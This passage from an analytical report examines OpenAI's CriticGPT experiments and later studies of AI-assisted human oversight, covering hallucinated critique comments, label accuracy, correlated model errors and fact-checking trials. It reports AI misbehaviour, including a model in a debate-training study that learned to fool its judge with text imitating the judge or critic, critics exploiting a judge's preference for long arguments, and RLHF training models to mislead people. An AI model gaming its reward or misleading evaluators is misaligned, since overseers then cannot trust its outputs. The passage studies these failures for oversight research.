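In the experiment closest to OpenAI's real purpose, the researchers looked for errors that trainers had missed. They took a large part of the ChatGPT training data that a trainer had rated "flawless" and had CriticGPT (RL only) write one critique of each answer. Most of these tasks did not involve code, so they were well outside the critic's training. When a critique reported a problem, a trainer reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the trainer decided that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially.

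For comparison, the researchers had second trainers re-rate "flawless" answers without critiques. These trainers gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

The two percentages describe different groups of answers, so they don't show that the critic made trainers four times as likely to find a serious problem. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, and McAleese and colleagues don't publish how many there were. Suppose the critic reported a problem in 250 of 1,000 "flawless" answers. Trainers would confirm 24% of those, or 60 answers, which is 6% of the 1,000 and the same share that second trainers found by themselves. If the critic had reported a problem in 750 answers, trainers would confirm 180, or 18% of the total. SiliconANGLE missed this distinction and reported that CriticGPT had found errors in 24% of the "flawless" data.

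The reviewers in the 24% group had also read the critique. It may have shown them a real error they would have overlooked, or persuaded them to mark down an answer for something false or minor. The researchers had no independent record of which answers were wrong, so we can't tell from the figures how often each happened. In a controlled experiment, they would have used only the answers that the critic flagged, shown the critique to a random half of the reviewers, and checked both groups' ratings against an expert's.

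The audit is a reasonable argument for using a critic to choose which answers to review again. Even in the example with 250 flagged answers, trainers would find 60 serious problems by reviewing a quarter of the data. McAleese and colleagues also tried sending trainers the answers whose critiques the reward model scored highest. This raised the chance of finding a real problem and reduced the share of hallucinated ones.

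## Did trainers working with the critic invent errors or miss them?

Critiques that trainers wrote with CriticGPT contained more invented problems than critiques by unaided trainers, but fewer than CriticGPT's own. Trainers using CriticGPT left out serious bugs less often than unaided trainers and about as often as CriticGPT alone. McAleese and colleagues measured both rates on detected bugs, which are natural mistakes in ChatGPT's code that an earlier trainer had caught.

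### Editing a pre-filled review

Assisted trainers got the same task as unaided ones, except that their review form already contained CriticGPT's critique. They could keep, reword or delete any comment and add new ones. Other trainers then rated the finished critiques in the same blind comparisons as before.

Trainers often kept CriticGPT's comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added new ones. So they did edit CriticGPT's draft, but mostly by choosing which comments to keep.

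The form may have affected which comments trainers kept. It was pre-filled with the critic's comments, and each one stayed unless the trainer removed it, so a trainer who was unsure about a claim could leave it in by doing nothing. In the earlier experiment on summaries by Saunders and colleagues, a trainer had to click on a model-written critique to adopt it. The pre-filled form probably lets more false comments through, though nobody compared the two designs.

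McAleese and colleagues don't give separate times for assisted and unaided trainers, so we can't tell from the median of about 50 minutes per critique whether the draft saved trainers time or gave them more to check.

### False problems

Unaided trainers reported the fewest nitpicks and hallucinated bugs, followed by trainers working with CriticGPT, CriticGPT alone, and ordinary ChatGPT. The researchers show these rates in bar charts without exact values, but they acknowledge that CriticGPT's rate is "still quite high".

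OpenAI claimed only that teams using CriticGPT had fewer false positives than the model working alone. D'Cruze (2024), in *OpenAI introduces CriticGPT, an AI tool that helps coders identify bugs*, wrongly reported that the teams had fewer than people working alone.

Assisted trainers seldom added comments, so most of their extra false problems probably came from CriticGPT, and trainers left them in because they believed them or didn't check. This is an inference, because McAleese and colleagues don't trace individual comments from CriticGPT's draft to the final critique.

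Raters marked only whether a critique contained any nitpick or false problem, so one false comment counted the same as four. If each comment independently had a 10% chance of being false, a critique with two comments would have a 19% chance of containing a false one (1 − 0.9²), and a critique with four would have a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴). Unaided trainers wrote fewer comments, so part of their advantage may come from writing less rather than from being more accurate.

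The same form can understate the benefit of editing. A trainer who deletes one of two false comments improves the critique, but it still contains a false problem.

### A hallucinated bug in the appendix

McAleese and colleagues print a CriticGPT critique in their appendix and note that at least one of its comments is a hallucinated bug, but they don't identify which. The critique is of a human participant's answer from the study by Perry and colleagues, where the task was to write two Python functions that encrypt and decrypt a string with a given key.

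CriticGPT's first comment is about the line `from Crypto.Cipher import AES`. According to the comment, `Cryptodome` is the preferred name for the encryption library pycryptodome, and importing it as `Crypto` risks a clash with pycrypto, an outdated and insecure library.

According to PyCryptodome's *Installation* page, developers import the library as `Crypto` if they install the `pycryptodome version, and as `Cryptodome` if they install `pycryptodomex`. The participant's line is therefore correct for the library CriticGPT named, and changing the import without installing the other version would stop the program from running. But the warning about a clash has some basis, because the same page advises against installing `pycryptodome` alongside the old library and recommends it only for applications in an isolated environment.

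The critique's other comment is about `encrypt_and_digest`, which returns an authentication tag with the encrypted message. The participant's code discards the tag. PyCryptodome's *Modern modes of operation for symmetric block ciphers* explains that a program uses the tag to check that it decrypted the message with the right key and that nobody altered it. The participant's `decrypt` function can't make that check without the tag, so this complaint is sound. The comment about the import is therefore the likelier hallucination, though it is partly true.

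The critique also seems to miss a more basic bug. The task is to write a function that encrypts a string, but the participant's code passes its input directly to the cipher. According to PyCryptodome's *Crypto.Cipher package* page, the cipher accepts bytes but not strings in Python 3. Calling the function with a string such as "hello" would cause an error unless the caller converted it to bytes first.

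CriticGPT caught this kind of mistake in another participant's answer to the same task. It correctly flagged that the code returned the decrypted message as bytes instead of converting it back to a string. It also flagged the lack of error handling for non-string input, which is a nitpick at best, since the task specifies a string.

A trainer who received the first critique as a draft should keep the comment about the tag, correct or delete the one about the import, and add one about strings. The trainer can check the two existing claims against the documentation. The problem with strings isn't in the draft, so the trainer has to think of it independently or run the function and see it fail. Trainers could run code, which CriticGPT couldn't do, so a person could add something useful here.

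### Bugs missing from the draft

Trainers wrote comprehensive critiques substantially more often with CriticGPT's help than without it, but no more often than CriticGPT did alone. This suggests that trainers did not regularly fill the gaps in its drafts.

A simple model shows how much they might have gained. Let c be the chance that the critic reports a particular bug, k the chance that a trainer keeps a correct comment about it, and a the chance that a trainer adds the bug when the critic missed it. The chance that the final critique includes the bug is

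c × k + (1 − c) × a

Suppose the critic reports 70% of the bugs, roughly the share of critiques from the best model version that were comprehensive. If trainers keep every correct comment and find half of the missed bugs, the team reports 85% of the bugs. If they keep every correct comment but add nothing, the team reports 70%. The team could also report 70% if trainers delete 5% of the correct comments and find about 12% of the missed bugs.

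The actual results are closer to the 70% cases, which suggests that trainers rarely found what CriticGPT had missed. The small number of comments they added also suggests this. CriticGPT may often have left them nothing to add, but by the estimate above, about three in ten drafts missed a clear and severe problem.

An earlier trainer had caught each of these bugs without help, so they weren't too hard for trainers in general. But the trainer who edited the draft was probably a different person, and some bugs may have been hard for both that trainer and the critic. Or trainers may have spent their time checking the draft's comments instead of reading the code for other problems. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Having trainers write their own comments before seeing CriticGPT's would have shown which bugs each of them could find unaided.

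If trainers do search less when they have a draft, their final critique will usually omit any bug the critic missed. Maja Trębacz, who ran the team experiments, later raised a similar concern about a newer OpenAI code reviewer. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), she, Arnesen and colleagues warned that people could start treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

### The trade-off between coverage and false claims

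McAleese and colleagues compare this trade-off to precision and recall. Precision is the share of problems listed in a critique that are real, and recall is the share of real problems that the critique lists. If code has four real problems and a critique lists five, of which three are real, its precision is 60% and its recall is 75%.

The researchers would have needed a complete list of the real problems in each answer to calculate these figures. They used ratings instead. Their chart shows how often each kind of critique beat others on comprehensiveness and on avoiding nitpicks and hallucinated bugs. Both are relative scores, so the chart doesn't show what share of CriticGPT's comments were true.

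Changing CriticGPT's search setting moves it along a curve on this chart. The models' best results form a frontier, where improving one score worsens the other. Teams of trainers and CriticGPT landed beyond this frontier because they were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false problems.

Here is an invented example with 100 answers, each containing one serious bug:

| Critiques | Serious bugs reported | False comments |
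|---|---|---|
| Critic set to write short critiques | 60 | 40 |
| Critic set to write long critiques | 70 | 120 |
| Long critiques, after trainers delete half of the false comments | 70 | 60 |

Switching from long to short critiques removes 80 false comments but loses 10 bugs. The trainers remove 60 false comments without losing any bugs. They can do this because they check each comment, for example by running the code, whereas the search uses only the reward model's score and the number of highlights.

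But the frontier includes only models, and unaided trainers reported fewer false problems than trainers working with CriticGPT did. Giving a trainer CriticGPT's draft therefore still means accepting more false claims to catch more bugs.

Whether it's worth trading one kind of mistake for the other depends on how much each harms the labels. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance would work best for RLHF, and they considered it too expensive to collect data and train a separate model for each setting. For OpenAI's newer reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat more missed bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time.

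### What the 60% figure means

The experiment's best-known result comes from OpenAI's announcement, which claims that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". OpenAI explains later in the post that a second trainer preferred the critique written by a person with CriticGPT to an unaided person's more than 60% of the time. McAleese and colleagues give the exact figure as 60.4%.

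At a win rate of 60.4%, raters would prefer the team's critique in about 604 of 1,000 comparisons, against 500 if they had no preference. Like the other win rates, this doesn't measure how many more bugs the teams caught.

News reports described the win rate as a 60% improvement. D'Cruze wrote that CriticGPT had "improved code review outcomes by 60%". Heise's *CriticGPT* (2024) reported that people who used it for coding performed 60 percent better, although participants in the experiment reviewed code rather than writing it. A 60% improvement could mean finding eight bugs where unaided trainers found five, but OpenAI published no result of that kind.

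The 69% interval for this win rate is 58.0% to 62.8%, which is 2.4 points, or about 1.02 standard errors, on either side of the estimate. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.6 points, so it runs from roughly 55.8% to 65.0%. Raters preferred the assisted critiques, though perhaps only modestly.

CriticGPT alone had a win rate of 62.8% against unaided trainers, 2.4 points higher than the teams' rate. Given the uncertainty, that difference is too small to show that editing made the critiques less popular, and there's no sign that it made them more popular. The researchers' summary of win rates doesn't directly compare the teams with CriticGPT.

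This is a little surprising, because the teams' critiques had fewer false problems and were about as comprehensive, and raters were instructed to favor accuracy. Raters may have given false problems little weight or failed to recognize some of them. The 60% figure is evidence that raters prefer critiques written by a trainer with CriticGPT to those written by a trainer without it. The evidence that the trainer improves on CriticGPT's draft is the lower rate of false problems.

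### When the critic is wrong

McAleese and colleagues report how often trainers kept and deleted comments overall, but they don't separate true comments from false ones. We therefore can't tell from these figures how often trainers kept a hallucinated bug or, more generally, what they did when the critic was wrong.

The overall numbers could look the same for very different trainers. Suppose CriticGPT writes 100 comments, 60 of them true and 40 false:

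| | Careful trainers | Careless trainers |
|---|---|---|
| True comments kept | 55 of 60 | 36 of 60 |
| False comments kept | 5 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Comments deleted in total | 40 | 40 |

The careless trainers delete true and false comments at the same rate. OpenAI's trainers were probably better than that. If they had deleted comments at random, they would often have removed the one about the serious bug, and their critiques would have been much less comprehensive than CriticGPT's. Their critiques were not much less comprehensive, and they added too few comments to make up for many such deletions. So trainers seem to have had some ability to recognize false comments, but we can't determine how much from the published results.

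The experiment also doesn't measure how often a false comment leads to a wrong label. Trainers wrote critiques rather than choosing between two answers, so they produced no preference labels. The paper warns only that hallucinated bugs "could mislead humans" into mistakes they might otherwise have avoided. OpenAI's announcement acknowledges that trainers "sometimes" do make labeling mistakes after seeing hallucinations, but it gives no rate and doesn't describe the cases.

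Even the measured rates of hallucinated bugs are less certain than the results for known bugs, because raters agreed significantly less about them. The researchers measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. If two raters disagree on 20% of yes-or-no questions and would disagree on 50% by chance, alpha is 0.6. This test used code with inserted bugs, but raters probably have the same difficulty with detected bugs, since a description of the known bug doesn't help them disprove a false claim about something else.

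Random disagreement of this kind would mostly make differences between groups harder to detect. Mistakes that trainers tend to share are a bigger concern, because the raters came from the same pool as the trainers who edited the drafts. If a comment like the one about `Cryptodome` sounds right to the editor, it may well sound right to the rater too. The false comments left after editing would then be the ones that raters were least likely to mark as false, so the teams' true rate of hallucinated bugs may be higher than the measured rate. Specialists could get a better estimate by checking a sample of the comments that trainers kept.

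## Do better critiques lead to better labels and better models?

OpenAI built CriticGPT to train a better ChatGPT. This works only if better critiques lead to more accurate labels, the labels lead to a better reward model, and the reward model leads to better code. McAleese and colleagues tested whether critiques help trainers find bugs, but assumed that this would improve the labels, the reward model, and the code.

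"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" describes the ideal test, which is to run RLHF with and without critiques for the trainers and compare the code that the two resulting models write. Because this is expensive, the paper assumes that data from trainers who catch more bugs would produce a better model. It adds that this assumption could fail, because a critic may remove some human biases but introduce others, and a new bias that runs consistently through the labels could make RLHF work worse.

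### The competition-code experiment

The researchers measured label accuracy directly in one experiment, reported in an appendix. They used programming contest problems, where tests can show whether a solution works. ChatGPT had trouble with the hard problems, so they sampled many attempts to get pairs in which one solution passed and the other failed. Trainers had 20 minutes to pick the working solution and couldn't run any code. Some saw a model-written critique of each solution, and others saw no critiques.

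The critiques didn't help significantly. The chart shows a slight improvement, but it could easily be chance. Trainers did much worse on harder problems, with or without critiques.

McAleese and colleagues suspect a mismatch in compute, since they drew many samples to find each pair of solutions but only one critique per solution. They used an early critic, about the size of GPT-4, without the search procedure, and didn't seriously try giving it more compute. The ban on running code probably mattered too, because trainers had to check each claim by tracing the code by hand.

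So this negative result is weak evidence against the finished CriticGPT, but it's the paper's only result on whether critiques lead trainers to the right choice.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports a later experiment on similar problems that gives some idea of when critiques help. A stronger language model wrote a solution and argued for it, and a weaker one judged whether it was correct, with or without a critic's opinion. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones.

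On 976 contest problems, adding a critic raised the score by 14.0 points for one pair of models (7.3 with a simpler prompt) and made no measurable difference for two others. It also helped both pairs tested on logic puzzles. Critics helped when they were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked their claims instead of just summarizing them. Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs of models. It would fit OpenAI's result, because on problems that ChatGPT rarely solved, a critic built from the same model may have been little better than the trainers at telling which solution was right.

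### How false flags affect a label

A critic can find many more bugs without making labels any more accurate. As an invented example, suppose a trainer compares a correct answer with one that contains a bug, and relies entirely on the critic. Let r be the chance that the critic flags the real bug, and f the chance that it wrongly flags the correct answer. The trainer believes every flag. If only one answer has a flag, the trainer picks the other, and otherwise the trainer guesses. The chance of a correct label is

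½ + ½(r − f)

To see why, suppose the critic flags only the faulty answer with probability a and only the correct one with probability b. The trainer is right in the first case, wrong in the second, and right half the time in all others, so the trainer's accuracy is a + ½(1 − a − b), or ½ + ½(a − b). Cases where the critic flags both answers add equally to r and f, so a − b equals r − f.

| Critic | r | f | Correct labels |
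|---|---|---|---|
| Misses most bugs, never invents any | 0.30 | 0 | 65% |
| Finds most bugs, invents some | 0.75 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Finds most bugs, invents many | 0.75 | 0.45 | 65% |

The critic in the last row finds two and a half times as many bugs as the one in the first row, and the labels are equally accurate. If the trainer checked its flags and rejected half of the false ones, f would fall to 0.225 and accuracy would rise to about 76%. (The formula ignores false flags on the faulty answer, which lead the trainer to the right label for the wrong reason.)

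OpenAI's main tests include no correct code, so they can't measure how often CriticGPT wrongly flags it. But CriticGPT's search procedure makes it comment on every answer, so a trainer who compared two answers and believed every comment would see both flagged and have to guess which was better. Any improvement in the labels therefore depends on the trainer recognizing which comments are false or trivial.

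In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, where critics helped at all, judges endorsed wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected correct answers about as often as before. The researchers consider endorsing a wrong answer the worse mistake because it rewards flawed work, while rejecting a correct answer only withholds a reward. This distinction mostly disappears in RLHF comparisons, because one wrong choice both raises the worse answer's score and lowers the better answer's score.

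### Why consistent errors are worse than random ones

Label accuracy isn't enough to predict model quality either, because two sets of labels with the same accuracy can produce very different models. Suppose two groups of trainers each label 80% of comparisons correctly. One group is careless and makes its mistakes at random. The other is wrong only when the worse answer hides errors from the user, which happens in a fifth of the comparisons. In those cases, it always prefers the worse answer because the program seems to run smoothly.

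In the careless group's labels, the better answer wins 80% of the time, whatever the type of bug. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model trained on these labels should score the better answer ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points, higher. That gap is smaller than it should be, but it favors the right answer, and more labels allow the reward model to estimate it more precisely. Training on the blind-spot group's labels leads the reward model to give higher scores to code that hides errors, and more labels reinforce that preference.

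Reinforcement learning then makes such code more common. InstructGPT's penalty for moving away from the starting model, with strength β, limits this but doesn't prevent it. If training maximizes the penalized reward, it multiplies the odds of a type of answer by e^(lead/β), where the lead is how many more points that type scores than the rest. If 1% of the model's answers hide errors at the start, their lead is one point, and β is 0.2, the odds rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and the share of these answers goes from 1% to 60%. Training rarely reaches this optimum, but it moves toward it.

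Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, in which students accepted more faulty programs after RLHF, involved a shared blind spot of this kind. In a pilot study, students wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all with simple inputs. The stand-in reward, given for passing the two simplest tests, correlated with the students' judgments (0.59) almost as well as those judgments correlated with one another (0.63). After RLHF, the students misjudged 45.7% of programs, up from 31.3%, even though they spent slightly longer on each.

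In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later inspected the study's code and found serious problems. In the reading-comprehension experiment, the software had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the story at all, so it couldn't assess whether an answer was correct. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

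Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, full stories, a newer language model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they withheld the missing information again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose, so the missing information can't fully explain the original result. Wen's team told them that it had limited the information deliberately to imitate realistic human evaluation, though the original paper doesn't mention this.

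Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, and they only partly checked the programming experiment. In that experiment, the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that students found hard to read. The reading-comprehension figures are now weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. The programming result is more credible, but the reported effect may be too large. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general point that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people.

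### Errors the critic shares with ChatGPT

When trainers work without a critic, some of their mistakes cancel out because one person catches what another misses. Fewer cancel out when the trainers share a critic. Using several different models as critics may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions. The typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

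The average of N judgments whose errors have correlation c is about as reliable as N / (1 + (N − 1)c) independent judgments. Ten people with a correlation of 0.2 are therefore equivalent to about 3.6 independent people, and ten models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.3 independent models. Forecasting is very different from code review, but a second or third model would add little there too if its errors were this similar.

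Models also share errors on questions with definite answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models on a 71-model leaderboard both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. When one model graded another, the grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given that answer itself.

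*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested this favoritism with nine judges and 39 models. Accurate models often agree even if their errors are unrelated. Two such models that are each right 90% of the time, for example, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The paper's similarity measure therefore corrects for chance agreement, much as Krippendorff's alpha does.

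All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the small Qwen model 41%. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

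CriticGPT and ChatGPT are closely related because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. If ChatGPT writes a bug because it misunderstands how a library works, CriticGPT may well have the same misunderstanding and miss the bug. They don't share every error, since CriticGPT found many bugs that ChatGPT had made. Training on bugs that people inserted may also have made CriticGPT a more independent reviewer. McAleese and colleagues didn't measure how often the two models make the same mistakes.

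Shared errors are also hard to notice from the labels. A developer might check quality by giving the same comparison to two trainers and seeing whether they agree, but if both have read the same critique, they may agree because it misled them both. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes this problem in panels of AI judges, where eight votes out of ten can look convincing even though several of the judges share a blind spot. Even using a different type of automated judge may not solve the problem. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a judge that was built differently.

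### Training a model with and without a critic

No published experiment appears to have trained one model on human labels made with critiques and another on labels made without them. The closest substitute is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026), which used a weaker language model in place of the human judge.

The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve math problems. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether each solution was correct, and the share of favorable votes was the reward. In a second version, a critic argued against the solution before the judge voted, and the critic's reward was the share of unfavorable votes. The same model acted as both solver and critic and was trained in both roles. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

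Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions contained text made to look like it came from the judge or a critic. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and the model kept its accuracy. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, against 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model rewarded for right answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the two-point gain, because developers can't tell when to stop training without an answer key.

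This supports the idea that critiques can lead to a better model, but some details are less encouraging for CriticGPT. In preliminary runs, critics that didn't learn alongside the model did no better than no critic. A labeling tool like CriticGPT would normally stay fixed while trainers use it, so it might stop being useful as ChatGPT changes. When critics had no length limit, they won nearly every time by exploiting the judge's preference for long arguments, until the researchers imposed limits of up to 150 words. And when the judge chose between two solutions, as trainers do in RLHF, the model learned to fool the judge faster than when the judge assessed one solution at a time.

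In CriticGPT's training, people rated critiques for accuracy and marked down those that reported false problems, while the DeepMind critic was trained mainly to win. People are also harder to fool than Flash Lite in some ways and easier in others. We can't tell from this experiment how the results would change with human trainers.

Some researchers use critiques to train the reward model directly. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a reward model that writes critiques and is rewarded when they resemble human ones. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses 60,000 comparisons, 12,000 of which include critiques derived from human feedback. The critiques give the reward model some information about why an answer is worse, which a preference label alone leaves out. Good human critiques are expensive, and model-written drafts corrected by trainers might be cheaper. Neither project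 tests whether showing critiques to trainers improves their labels.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A developer could collect pairs of answers to programming tasks and randomly assign each pair to trainers who work alone or to trainers who see critiques. Some answers should be entirely correct, so that the developer can measure f as well as r. Both groups should get the same number of paid hours, because trainers who spend ten minutes checking a critique produce fewer labels for the same money. The developer could also collect labels from the critic alone to see whether the trainers improve on them.

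The developer would then train a reward model on each set of labels, and use each reward model to train a copy of the same starting model. It would measure the accuracy of the labels, the reward models and the finished models with complete sets of tests that neither the trainers nor the critic had seen. If the labels improved but the finished model didn't, the critic's remaining errors might be the consistent kind. The developer should test the models at several points in training, since a reward model's flaws may have little effect until the model has learned to exploit them. Repeating the experiment with a critic from another company would show how much shared errors matter.

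The experiment would be expensive, as McAleese and colleagues wrote. At 20 minutes per label, 10,000 labels take about 3,300 hours for each group. If the effect were as small as DeepMind's two points, detecting it reliably with a simple comparison would take roughly 7,000 test answers from each model, and the developer would have to repeat the training runs to rule out chance. A smaller model would be cheaper to train, but trainers might spot its mistakes easily enough without a critic.

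## What have later experiments found about people who judge with AI help?

No developer seems to have published an experiment like that one. Researchers have measured how well people judge with AI help on other tasks, such as checking facts, answering exam questions and describing videos. Few of these experiments involve code, but they show when AI help makes people more accurate and when it misleads them.

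### Better than people alone, but often worse than the AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, it used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. People with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average assisted person ahead of about 74% of unaided people. But people with AI help did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23).

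The results depended largely on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. When people were more accurate, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was more accurate, people with its help did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One experiment found both patterns using the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. On bird photographs, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule the AI.

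Results also depended on the kind of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, combinations seemed to do better (g = 0.19), though this could be chance. Writing a critique is a creative task in this sense, so CriticGPT's team experiment, where teams did about as well as the critic alone, tested the more favorable kind of task. A preference label is a choice between options, so trainers who use a critic to choose between two programs could end up less accurate than the critic itself.

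That is only a rough prediction, because the results varied widely between experiments, the participants ranged from doctors to online workers, and most of the AI systems were much older than today's language models.

### Ten groups of fact-checkers

Google DeepMind has run a larger and more recent experiment on people who rate a language model's output. The company calls this problem "amplified oversight". Its safety paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the aim as a training signal as good as a person could give if they understood all of the model's reasons and had unlimited time to reflect. The paper also suggests training models on written critiques of their answers, which could carry more information than ordinary feedback.

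In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given users in late 2023 and early 2024. One representative sentence, about nitrogen and phosphorus in lakes, is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Raters could search the web, and the researchers counted each rating as "accurate" or "inaccurate". They treated the majority verdict of three raters with special training in fact-checking as correct.

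The researchers also built an AI fact-checker from Gemini 1.5 Pro. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotes, explains whether they support each claim, and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining outputs that agreed with that verdict.

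In the first round, 475 people recruited online rated the sentences without help and were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority vote for each sentence raised this to 80.6%, still below the AI's 87.7%.

In the second round, the researchers divided the raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked alone, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. In the debate version, for example, raters saw two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't.

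The main comparison uses the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or less. The AI was right on only 60.5% of these, so raters had many chances to follow it into a mistake. Unaided raters in this round scored 67.3% on them. (One chart has 69.3%, but the lower figure fits the paper's other results.)

### When the assistant is wrong

People over-rely on an AI assistant when they accept its output even though it is wrong, and under-rely on it when they ignore output that is right. Jain and colleagues measured both by splitting the 280 sentences according to whether the AI's verdict was correct. They used the same split for groups who never saw the verdict.

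| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | no clear change | no clear change |
| Debate | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Verdict and confidence | higher than unaided | lower than unaided |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% (estimated) |
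| Quotes, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | lower than unaided |

The paper shows the last column mostly as a chart, but the 45% follows from other numbers. Raters who saw quotes, reasoning and verdicts scored 69.8% overall and 86% when the AI was right. If the AI was right on 60.5% of the sentences, these raters must have scored about 45% on the rest. With this kind of help, then, raters correctly judged fewer than half of the sentences the AI got wrong, while unaided raters got most of them right.

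The gains and losses nearly canceled out, and the improvement over unaided raters was too small to distinguish from chance. Search results with quotes were the only kind of help that clearly raised overall accuracy, to 73.3%. The quotes helped raters when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong, perhaps because even a mistaken AI can find a useful source.

Debate didn't make raters over-rely on the AI, but it didn't help them either, and overall accuracy was 64.9%. The researchers hadn't trained the model to argue both sides, and its two outputs contained twice as much text as any other version. Raters may have ignored the outputs.

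It might seem that showing everything would pay off with a more accurate assistant. If the assistant is right with probability q, the raters' accuracy is

q × (accuracy when it is right) + (1 − q) × (accuracy when it is wrong)

With the figures in the table, showing quotes, reasoning and verdicts becomes better than showing only search results and quotes once q passes about 74%. But once q passes about 76%, the assistant's own verdicts are more accurate than those of the raters who see them. That leaves almost no range in which showing everything is the best choice. (This assumes that raters would behave the same way with a better assistant, which the experiment didn't test.)

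Warnings and bonuses didn't solve the problem. The researchers repeatedly told raters that the AI's output could be misleading, and they reran three versions of the experiment with a bonus, equal to raters' hourly pay, for scoring at least 80%. Raters who saw quotes, reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. Every kind of help also made raters slower.

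*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) cites a later study by Xu and colleagues with a similar result. When people saw a model's answers directly, they relied too much on them for the low-confidence items where human input was most needed.

In both fact-checking and code labeling, a person decides whether a model's output is correct, with help from an assistant that is usually more accurate than they are. But these raters spent only about four minutes per sentence and had no special training in fact-checking. OpenAI's trainers took far longer and could run the code to disprove a false claim, whereas the fact-checkers often had no way to disprove one.

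A critique like CriticGPT's consists mostly of reasoning and verdicts. For code, showing only evidence might mean giving the trainer a test input and its result, such as the leap-year function returning True for 1900, and letting the trainer decide whether that is a bug. DeepMind's results make this worth trying, but its experiment didn't include code.

### Letting confidence decide who labels

A developer can use the AI's label when the AI is confident and a person's label when it isn't, instead of helping raters with every sentence. Jain and colleagues call this confidence-based hybridization. It works only if the AI's confidence reflects its accuracy and people are more accurate than the AI on the items where its confidence is low.

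On the 280 sentences where the AI had low confidence, the majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time, against 60.5% for the AI. Using the human labels for these sentences, which made up 14.6% of the total, raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% confidence threshold using the same sentences, so the gain on new ones might be slightly smaller.

They then had 264 people rate low-confidence sentences with the help of search results and quotes. Using these labels raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, and the researchers present this as evidence that dividing the work and helping raters are both worthwhile. But they acknowledge that practice may have contributed, since this round was open to people who had taken part before, while the unaided labels came from the first round.

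Their third round suggests that it did. By then, unaided raters were right 82.7% of the time across all the sentences, up from 75.1%. The researchers again combined the AI's confident labels with majority votes from raters:

| Help for raters in the third round | Accuracy of the combined labels |
|---|---|
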